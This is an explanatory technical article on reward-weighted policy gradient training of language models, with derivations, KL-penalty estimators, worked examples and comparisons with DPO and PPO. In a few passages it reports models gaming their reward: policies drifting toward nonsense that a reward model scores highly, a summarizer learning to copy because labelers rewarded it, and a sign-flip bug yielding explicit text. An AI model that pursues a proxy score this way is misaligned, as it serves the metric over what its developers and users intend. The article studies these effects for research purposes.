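# Reward-weighted policy gradient for language models, and how it differs from preference-pair methods

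## Language models, rewards and the aim of training

Reward-weighted policy gradient trains a language model on its own output. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical score, and the training step scales each response's update to the model by that score, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A model first learns to predict general text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reward-weighted policy gradient to make it follow instructions, keep to a style or solve problems in mathematics and programming. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) serve the same purpose, and the three methods share most of their mathematics.

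### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained with human feedback, has 50,257 of them. Given a prompt x, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the response y is complete. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token:

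π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. Its *policy* is a probability distribution over those actions, and here the policy is the language model π. Each token can count as an action, but many implementations treat the entire response as a single action, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

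The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log π(y|x), the log-likelihood of the response, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If a response of three tokens has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Using the sum also avoids numbers too small for the computer to represent. For 500 tokens with probability one half each, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, while the log-likelihood is about −347. In training, the gradient of the response's log-likelihood is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token contributes a term to the update.

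Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of the log-likelihood. The developer collects prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average of log π(y|x) over the collection. Each step follows the log-likelihood gradient ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes the given response more probable. Probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of the given token lowers the combined probability of the others.

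Supervised training treats every response in such a collection as equally worth imitating, and someone has to produce each one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that judgements of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that supervised training alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text. A reward applies to whatever the model generates, including its mistakes.

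### Where the reward comes from

A reward is a single number r(x, y) for a whole response. One way to get this number is to ask a person to rate the response. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, so one might give a 6 where the other gave an 8. Scores also bunched on a few values, which made careless work hard to detect, and drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing model. The team switched to asking which of four responses was best. Two of the researchers still agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

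People are also too slow to score every response. Those experiments used at most 60,000 human labels but about two million sampled responses, so a second network, the reward model, had to stand in for the labelers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score. Developers fit it to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests between pairs, which takes the probability that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l to be

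P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Lambert stresses that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability or the loss. A Bradley-Terry reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. To deal with this, Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses.

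How well such a reward captures what people want varies a good deal with the task. With 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88% of cases. With 60,000 comparisons on summarization, it learned to copy, which the labelers rewarded but was not quite what the researchers wanted. Its summaries of news articles consisted of whole sentences from the source 98% of the time, and labelers preferred them to the human-written reference summaries in 84% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

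For some tasks, a program can score the response by checking, for instance, whether the final answer matches a known solution or whether generated code passes its tests. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward and is often 1 or 0. This scoring doesn't require a learned model, but the check can still miss errors, such as a wrong argument that ends in the right number. Verifiable rewards also don't cover most of what people ask of a model, since no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

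### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward in hand, the plain aim would be to maximize its average over the policy's own responses. The usual objective subtracts a penalty. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives it in its standard form:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that is usually the supervised fine-tuned version from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

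KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

again averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference. For the cheerful stories, Ziegler and colleagues aimed at a divergence of 10, which means that a typical continuation was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the trained policy as under the original model. Spread over 24 tokens that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

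The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. One can include the penalty in the reward of each response, as r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and train on the result. Further gains in reward require increasingly large moves away from π_ref. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

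The KL penalty is used mainly because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was fitted to. It can give high scores to nonsense that the reference model would rarely produce, and training will push the policy toward such text because it raises the score. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, and it produced continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". The penalty also keeps responses varied, and it sometimes supplies part of the task. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

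A bug in the same project accidentally showed the separate effects of the two terms. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce text that labelers would rate poorly. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else. The text remained fluent because the KL penalty still held the model near natural language.

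### The ideal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

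*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. For a fixed prompt, write the reward as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · E[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))] = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the maximum occurs only at π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

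A small example shows what β does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The best policy is then:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ideal policy depends on the reward r and on β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels in Z(x), which suits a Bradley-Terry reward because it is defined only up to such a constant. Responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and keeps the relative probabilities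 of the correct answers unchanged.

Without the KL penalty, the objective is average reward alone, which is highest when all probability is on the best response, or on the best ones if several tie. It does not favour a varied mixture of tied responses over a single one. Korbak and colleagues call this concentration of probability distribution collapse. They argue that even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would always give the same answer. They conclude that the KL term explains the success of RLHF more than reward maximization does, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem.

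That conclusion looks too strong for verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, as do GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. In his group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero in its final recipe. One reason he gives is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models. He also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the starting model even when no term in the objective encourages this. Unlimited training would lead to the collapsed optimum, but real training runs stop well short of it.

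The penalized optimum, π*, is also impractical to compute exactly, because for a continuation of 24 tokens Z(x) is a sum over about 10¹¹³ sequences. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward π* would earn by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), but this worked only for small divergences from that model. After two million samples, their trained policies still earned clearly less than the estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

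### Reward weighting, DPO and full RLHF

Reward weighting samples responses from the policy, scores them, and takes a step along the log-likelihood gradient of each response, multiplied by its reward or by a weight computed from rewards. DPO rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy's own log-probabilities, then fits the policy directly to preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Full RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons and then optimizes the policy with PPO, which uses another network to predict rewards and limits how much each update can change the policy.

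The name "full RLHF" can mislead, because reward weighting with a learned reward model is also reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses the same comparisons and can use the same reward model and penalized objective. The methods differ in the models and samples they need. By Lambert's count, the simple reward-weighted version needs the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference copy, while PPO adds a value model, another large network to train. DPO differs more, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO as one approximate optimizer of the penalized objective, and DPO as a different route that starts from the closed-form solution.

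### A short history

Williams published the basic reward-weighted estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Ranzato and colleagues (2015) and Wu and colleagues (2016) applied reinforcement learning to translation, using BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, as the reward. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to human comparisons could train agents in simulated environments. Ziegler and colleagues combined human comparisons, a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO to train a pretrained language model in 2019. PPO became the default after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, because many early projects built on what people knew of OpenAI's method. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO as a simpler alternative in 2023. From 2024 researchers also returned to estimators close to Williams's, which avoid the memory PPO needs for its value model.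 One of these, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), became especially popular for training models to reason.

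## How a reward scales a log-likelihood update

A language model's parameters affect its average reward only through the probabilities of its responses. Computing that average exactly would require summing over every possible response, and there are far too many, so the reward-weighted update uses a few samples instead.

### From average reward to a sampled gradient

Take a single prompt x, leave the KL penalty aside for now, and write θ for the model's parameters. The average reward is

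J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, since a wrong answer stays wrong however the parameters change. Differentiation therefore acts only on the probabilities:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y)

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out the obstacle. This sum is not an average under the policy, because its terms lack the factor π_θ(y|x), so one cannot estimate it directly by sampling responses from the model. A rule of calculus supplies the missing factor. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument:

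∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π · ∇ log π

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its response, so the sum is an average over the policy's own samples. We can estimate it by drawing N responses from the policy, computing r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) for each, and taking the mean. Individual estimates vary, but the estimate is unbiased, so its average over repeated sampling is the true gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, add that the estimate is also unbiased for the gradient of the whole training objective, as long as the prompts are drawn at random from the training distribution.

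Dividing by π corrects for how often each response is sampled. A response with probability 0.5 appears in half the samples, and one with probability 0.005 appears in one in 200. For the same absolute change in probability, the division gives each appearance of the rarer response 100 times as much weight.

The reward can come from any scoring procedure, even one whose score jumps from 0 to 1 when a single character changes, because the derivation never differentiates the reward with respect to the text.

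Williams's name for the method, REINFORCE, is an acronym for the same product. Lambert quotes the expansion as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the log-likelihood gradient.

### A supervised step with a weight

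REINFORCE uses the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning, ∇ log π(y|x), but the model writes the response y itself, and the reward r(x, y) multiplies the step. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, each step is a supervised step on the correct responses alone. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs of the model being trained. They show that, with these rewards, REINFORCE does gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions.

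Training on the model's own text has a consequence that training on human text does not. Suppose every response earned a reward of 1. The average update would be

E[∇ log π] = Σ_y π · ∇ log π = Σ_y ∇π = ∇(Σ_y π) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. A model that imitates all its own samples equally goes nowhere on average, although each single step still moves it in some random direction. All the systematic learning comes from differences between rewards. The same identity is the reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged.

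### Three responses, worked in full

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9.

Let the parameters be three numbers called logits, one per response. The model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. The gradient of a response's log-likelihood with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to each of the other two logits, the gradient is minus the probability of the response that logit belongs to. The table lists what one sample of each response contributes.

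| Sampled response | Probability | Reward | Log-likelihood gradient on the logits of A, B, C | Reward × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−1.0, −0.6, 1.6) |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives the expected gradient:

0.5 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (−1.0, −0.6, 1.6) = (0.05, −0.27, 0.22)

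The expected gradient raises the logit of C, the best response, the most. It lowers B's logit and raises A's slightly, because A's reward of 1 is just above the average of 0.9. In general, the expected gradient on the logit of response k is π_k · (r_k − J), the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward J. A step of size 1 along this gradient changes the probabilities of A, B and C to about 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25 and raises the average reward from 0.9 to 1.02.

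The update from a single sample can point in a different direction. Half the time the policy produces A, and the update is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), which raises A and lowers both B and C, even though C has twice A's reward. A step of size 1 would cut C's probability from 0.20 to 0.14. The average reward would still rise, to 0.95, because B also becomes less probable, but the policy would produce the best response less often. If the policy produces C instead, a step of the same size would raise C's probability to 0.74.

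The update is correct only on average over samples, and small batches often differ from that average. With four samples, C has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of not appearing, and nearly every batch without C lowers its probability. With sixteen samples, the chance that C does not appear is under 3%. Small steps also help, because the errors of many successive steps partly cancel before the policy has moved far.

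### Responses with no reward, a negative reward or no samples

Samples of B have a reward of 0, so they produce no update. The expected gradient on B is still the most negative of the three, and B's probability falls because updates on samples of A and C lower it. Whether a response gains or loses probability over time depends on how its reward compares with the average.

A negative reward reverses the step. If B's reward were −1, a sample of B would contribute (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), which lowers B's logit and raises the other two. A's logit rises more than C's, although C is the better response, because a negative sample does not indicate which alternative is better, and the probability B loses goes mostly to responses that were already probable.

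A good response that the policy never produces contributes nothing to the update. The expected gradient on a response is π_k · (r_k − J), which shrinks with the response's probability π_k. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A batch of sixteen samples then includes a correct solution only 1.6% of the time. In all other batches, every reward is 0 and no update happens. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of policy gradient removes this limit, so the model must already produce some correct answers or an engineer must supply them. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning.

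The toy example overstates the problem because a real model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so a step that raises one correct solution also raises others that share its wording or method. Improving on easier prompts can also make correct answers to harder ones likely enough to be sampled. Sampling temperature matters too, since it controls how strongly generation favours the most probable tokens. Lambert warns that a very low temperature makes the samples too alike, while a very high one produces too many malformed answers.

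The samples must also be fresh. Suppose training has moved the three probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the average reward is 1.7. The true gradient is now (−0.07, −0.17, 0.24), which continues to favour C. An old batch with A, B and C in the original proportions would instead give

0.5 × 1 × (0.9, −0.1, −0.8) + 0.2 × 2 × (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2) = (0.41, −0.09, −0.32)

This update would push the policy back toward A and away from the best response. The rewards are still correct, but the derivation requires the sample proportions to match the policy's probabilities, and the old proportions no longer do. Corrections for samples from an older policy exist, but they introduce other problems.

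### The training loop and the loss in code

In its basic form, one round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Generate one or more responses to each prompt with the current policy.
3. Score each finished response with the reward model, the checking program or a person.
4. Turn each reward into a weight. In the plainest version the weight is the reward itself, but most implementations subtract a baseline and many include the KL penalty here.
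5. Run the model over the prompts and finished responses to get the log-probability of every response token, and add these up for each response.
6. Compute the loss, differentiate it and update the parameters.
7. Discard the responses and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Generation usually takes longer than step 5, for which, as Han and Hu note, a single forward pass over the finished response is enough.

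The loss itself takes very little code. In the style of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and close to a snippet in Lambert's textbook, it reads:

```
logp = (token_logp * response_mask).sum(-1)
loss = -(weight.detach() * logp).mean()
loss.backward()
```

The first line adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens. The mask is 1 on those tokens and 0 on the prompt, because the model did not generate the prompt. The second line multiplies each sum by its weight and averages over the batch, with a minus sign because the optimizer minimizes. The third computes the gradient. `detach` holds the weight constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability, as in the derivation. Detaching makes no difference when the weight is a score from a checking program, because no derivative could pass through the score. It matters when the weight includes a KL penalty, which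 depends on the policy's probabilities.

The value of this loss is a poor guide to progress, so one has to monitor training by the average reward. A single sample of A gives a loss of −1 × log 0.5 = 0.69 and a sample of B gives 0, but neither number measures how good the policy is. The loss is used for its gradient, which matches ∇J only at the parameters that produced the samples.

### One action or many

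Reinforcement learning can treat the whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. In the token view, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token extends it. Han and Hu assign the full reward r(x, y) to the token that ends the response and zero to every other token.

With a reward only at the end, both views lead to the same update. The log-likelihood gradient is a sum over tokens, so

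r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_t r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. In the token view, the weight on a token is the total reward from that token onward. Since all of the reward comes last, this total is r(x, y) for the first token and for every later one.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, therefore treat the whole response as one action. They point out that the transitions between states involve no chance, because adding a known token to a known text has only one outcome. Treating the response as one action makes the task a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with one situation, one choice and one reward. *RAPID* (2025), which presents an algorithm for small language models, sets up its training problem the same way.

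The equality depends on two conditions. The first is that later rewards count in full. Much of reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay, and a factor of 0.99 would leave the first token of a 500-token response with less than 1% of the reward. Lambert argues that this would down-weight early tokens for no principled reason, and says virtually all RLHF implementations set the factor to 1. The second condition is that no reward arrives before the end. If a model earns rewards along the way, such as after separate steps of a task, a token cannot influence the rewards that came before it. Shen and colleagues show that those earlier rewards contribute zero to the expected gradient, by the same identity that makes E[∇ log π] zero, so leaving them out of the token's weight changes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

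Giving every token the same weight raises or lowers the probability of good and bad steps together. Suppose a solution to an algebra problem contains 300 tokens and the only mistake comes at token 250. If the final weight is negative, the update lowers the probability of all 300 tokens, including the 249 correct ones before the mistake. If a solution takes a useless detour but still ends correctly, the update reinforces the detour too.

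Averaging over many samples corrects these errors, but slowly. Suppose the model finishes correctly 60% of the time after a sound first step and 10% of the time after an unsound one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the sound step gets an average weight of 0.6 and the unsound one 0.1, so over many samples the update favours the sound step by the right amount. In any one sample, though, the sound step has a 40% chance of getting a reward of 0, and the unsound step has a 10% chance of getting a reward of 1. The final reward is therefore an unbiased but noisy estimate of the expected reward after a given token. This noise slows learning, especially for long responses, where any one token has less influence on the outcome.

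Weighting each token more precisely requires an estimate of how promising a partial response is, and PPO trains a value model to provide one. A separate scorer can instead reward intermediate steps, but *RAPID* reports that such rewards may not help on mathematics and code, because it is hard to tell midway whether a response is on the right track. The experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues comparing whole-response with per-token training belong with the discussion of PPO.

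Many implementations also divide the sum over tokens by the response length. Lambert notes that this is an implementation habit and does not come from the derivation. The division reduces the weight of each token in long responses and so changes which responses influence training most.

### Where the KL penalty goes

The usual objective subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the update also needs the gradient of the divergence. The product rule gives two terms:

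∇KL = Σ_y ∇π · log(π/π_ref) + Σ_y π · ∇ log π

The second sum is zero by the identity above. Applying ∇π = π · ∇ log π to the first leaves

∇KL = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

This has the same form as the reward gradient, with a log-ratio in place of the reward. We can therefore use the penalized reward, R = r − β · log(π/π_ref), as the weight and treat it as a constant when differentiating. Ignoring R's dependence on θ still gives the exact expected gradient, because the omitted term averages to zero.

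In the three-response example, let the reference probabilities be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and let β be 0.5. C is twice as probable as under the reference, so its weight falls from 2 to 1.65. A is less probable than under the reference, so its weight rises from 1 to 1.09. The expected gradient changes from (0.05, −0.27, 0.22) to (0.11, −0.26, 0.16), so the policy still moves toward C, but less strongly.

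Whole-response methods add the log-ratios of all tokens into one penalty for the response. PPO usually applies each token's log-ratio as a penalty at that token, rather than at the end of the response, so a token's weight includes only its own log-ratio and those of later tokens.

The penalty can also be a separate term in the loss, a placement that GRPO made popular. However, simply adding β · log(π/π_ref) to the loss and differentiating it does not work. Because log π_ref does not depend on θ, it drops out of the gradient. The remaining term, β · ∇ log π, averages to zero over the policy's samples, so it adds noise without moving the policy toward the reference model on average, even though the reported KL value looks plausible.

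Other formulas do pull the policy toward the reference. For one token, let ℓ = log(π/π_ref) and w = π_ref/π. K1 is ℓ, K2 is ½ℓ², and K3, which GRPO uses, is ℓ + w − 1. K3 has the same average as K1, but it varies less from sample to sample and is never negative. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, as a loss term, K2 gives the gradient of the intended penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), at each token, while K3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). An overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites two groups of researchers who recommend K2 for this reason.

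In practice, K2 and K3 differ in how strongly they pull the model back toward the reference. Differentiating K2 gives ℓ · ∇ log π, and differentiating K3 gives (1 − w) · ∇ log π. For a token that has become 1,000 times as probable as under the reference, the multiplier is 6.9 with K2 and just under 1 with K3. For a token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the multipliers are −2.3 and −9. K3 therefore pulls back strongly when tokens become much less likely than under the reference, but comparatively weakly when the model starts producing text that the reference would almost never produce. A KL penalty on a learned reward is mainly supposed to prevent that kind of text.

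*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. The experiments trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. The sign of K3 may explain the collapse. When a token has a tenth of its reference probability, K3 is 6.7, and subtracting it from the reward lowers the token's probability further. K1 is negative in this case, so subtracting it raises the probability back toward the reference.

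The other two configurations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, trained stably, and K1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain, compared with 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues recommend using configurations with an unbiased gradient by default.

Their derivation supports that advice better than the size of the gains does. Lower β gave better scores in both configurations, and the same β may not constrain the policy equally in both. So some of the gap may come from a weaker constraint rather than a more accurate gradient. The experiments also used only verifiable rewards, which are harder to over-optimize than a reward model.

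## Gradient steps, weighted fitting and filtering

Researchers use "reward-weighted" for two training procedures. A gradient method samples new responses from the policy, takes one step along their weighted log-likelihood gradients, and then discards the responses. Weighted fitting keeps the batch of responses as a weighted supervised dataset and trains on it, often for many steps, until the policy matches it. Both use the same loss, −weight × log π(y|x), so the code for a single step can be identical.

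### One step and a full fit

Let μ be the policy that produced the samples. A weighted fit maximizes

F(θ) = Σ_y μ(y|x) · w(y) · log π_θ(y|x)

where w(y) is the weight on response y, which must not be negative. Its gradient is Σ_y μ · w · ∇ log π_θ. At the first step π_θ still equals μ, so with w = r this is exactly the policy gradient ∇J. After that step the policy has changed, but the batch still has the proportions of μ. A gradient method would now draw new samples, while a fit continues on the old ones. If the model can represent any distribution, the fit ends at

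π_fit(y|x) = μ(y|x) · w(y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one.

Consider again the responses A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2. With the raw rewards as weights, the gradient of the fit on each logit is μ_k · r_k − 0.9 · π_k. At the start this gives (0.05, −0.27, 0.22), the same expected gradient as before. The fit stops at (0.556, 0, 0.444), where its gradient is zero. The average reward there is 1.44, so A's reward of 1 is now below average. The policy gradient at that point is about (−0.25, 0, 0.25), and a method with fresh samples would continue to shift probability from A to C until C had nearly all of it. The stale batch in the earlier example pushed the policy back toward A because its update pointed toward this same point, which the policy had already passed.

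The choice of weights determines where a full fit ends:

| Weights for the full fit | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Raw reward r | 0.556 | 0 | 0.444 | 1.44 |
| exp(r/β) with β = 1 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.38 |
| 1 if r is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 1.29 |
| 1 for the best response, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

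Adding 10 to every reward does not change which responses are better, but the raw weights become 11, 10 and 12, and the full fit barely moves the policy, to (0.505, 0.275, 0.220). Its average reward on the original scale rises only from 0.90 to 0.94. The exponential fit does not change, because every weight grows by the same factor, e¹⁰, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z. The gradient method's expected update, π_k · (r_k − J), also stays the same, because the average J rises by 10 too, but individual updates become much noisier.

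The raw fit does worse because the extra 10 adds the term 10 · Σ_y μ · log π_θ to F, which rewards the policy for imitating μ. This term has zero gradient at the start, so it doesn't affect the first step, but it pulls the policy back toward μ more strongly the further the policy moves away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, on samples from μ, adding a constant to the rewards acts like a KL penalty toward μ.

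### Exponential weights

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007, building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997. Each round samples from the current policy and then fits the next policy to those samples with weights exp(r/β), which are positive even when the reward is negative. When β is large, all weights are close to 1 and the fit is nearly plain imitation, but a few high-reward samples dominate when β is small. At β = 0.25, for example, one sample of C counts as much as 2,981 samples of B.

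A full fit gives μ(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), which is the ideal policy of the KL-penalized objective with μ in place of the reference model. If the samples come from the reference model, one full fit would therefore reach the penalized optimum, π*, without further sampling. *DRIFT* applies this idea to multi-turn conversations and tasks. It samples them from a fixed reference policy, computes weights from their total rewards and runs weighted supervised fine-tuning. Its abstract reports results that match or exceed those of reinforcement learning baselines. However, if good responses are rare under the reference model, a finite batch contains too few of them to fit. Ziegler and colleagues met the same limitation when they estimated the reward of π* by reweighting samples.

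Repeating the procedure changes its target. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that N complete rounds, each on samples from the latest model, multiply the original distribution by w to the power N. The proof is for flow-matching models, which generate images, but the algebra is the same for a language model. With exponential weights, N rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by N. Four rounds at β = 1 would take the example to about (0.044, 0.0005, 0.956), and further rounds would put almost all the probability on C. Each round stays near the previous policy, but the policy can still drift far from the original model over many rounds, so Fan and colleagues add a penalty on that distance.

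Even the first step with exponential weights differs from a step on the raw reward. In the example, the expected gradient is (−0.21, −0.64, 0.85), so A's logit falls, whereas a step on the raw reward raises it slightly. The two directions agree only when β is large, because exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) refines reward-weighted regression by replacing exp(r/β) with exp((r − V)/β), where V is a learned prediction of the average reward in the current situation. Subtracting V divides all the weights for a given prompt by the same number, so it doesn't change the fitted distribution for a single prompt, but it removes the imbalance between prompts with different average rewards. Without this correction, if the responses to an easy prompt all have rewards 10 points higher than those to a hard one, then at β = 1 the easy prompt's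 samples get about 22,000 times the weight of the hard prompt's, and a network trained on both prompts learns almost nothing about the hard one.

In experiments on simulated bodies, such as a humanoid performing a spinning kick, Peng and colleagues found that V was crucial to good performance. They also kept samples from earlier policies in a buffer and fitted to the mixture, which makes μ an average of past policies. They capped the weights because occasional very large weights could make the gradients explode.

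The early evidence on language models was mixed. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 100,000 existing responses scored by a reward model. GPT-4 graded the results on 160 prompts:

| Method | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 |
| Filtering out low-reward responses | 6.05 |
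| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.45 |
| PPO | 7.02 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 |

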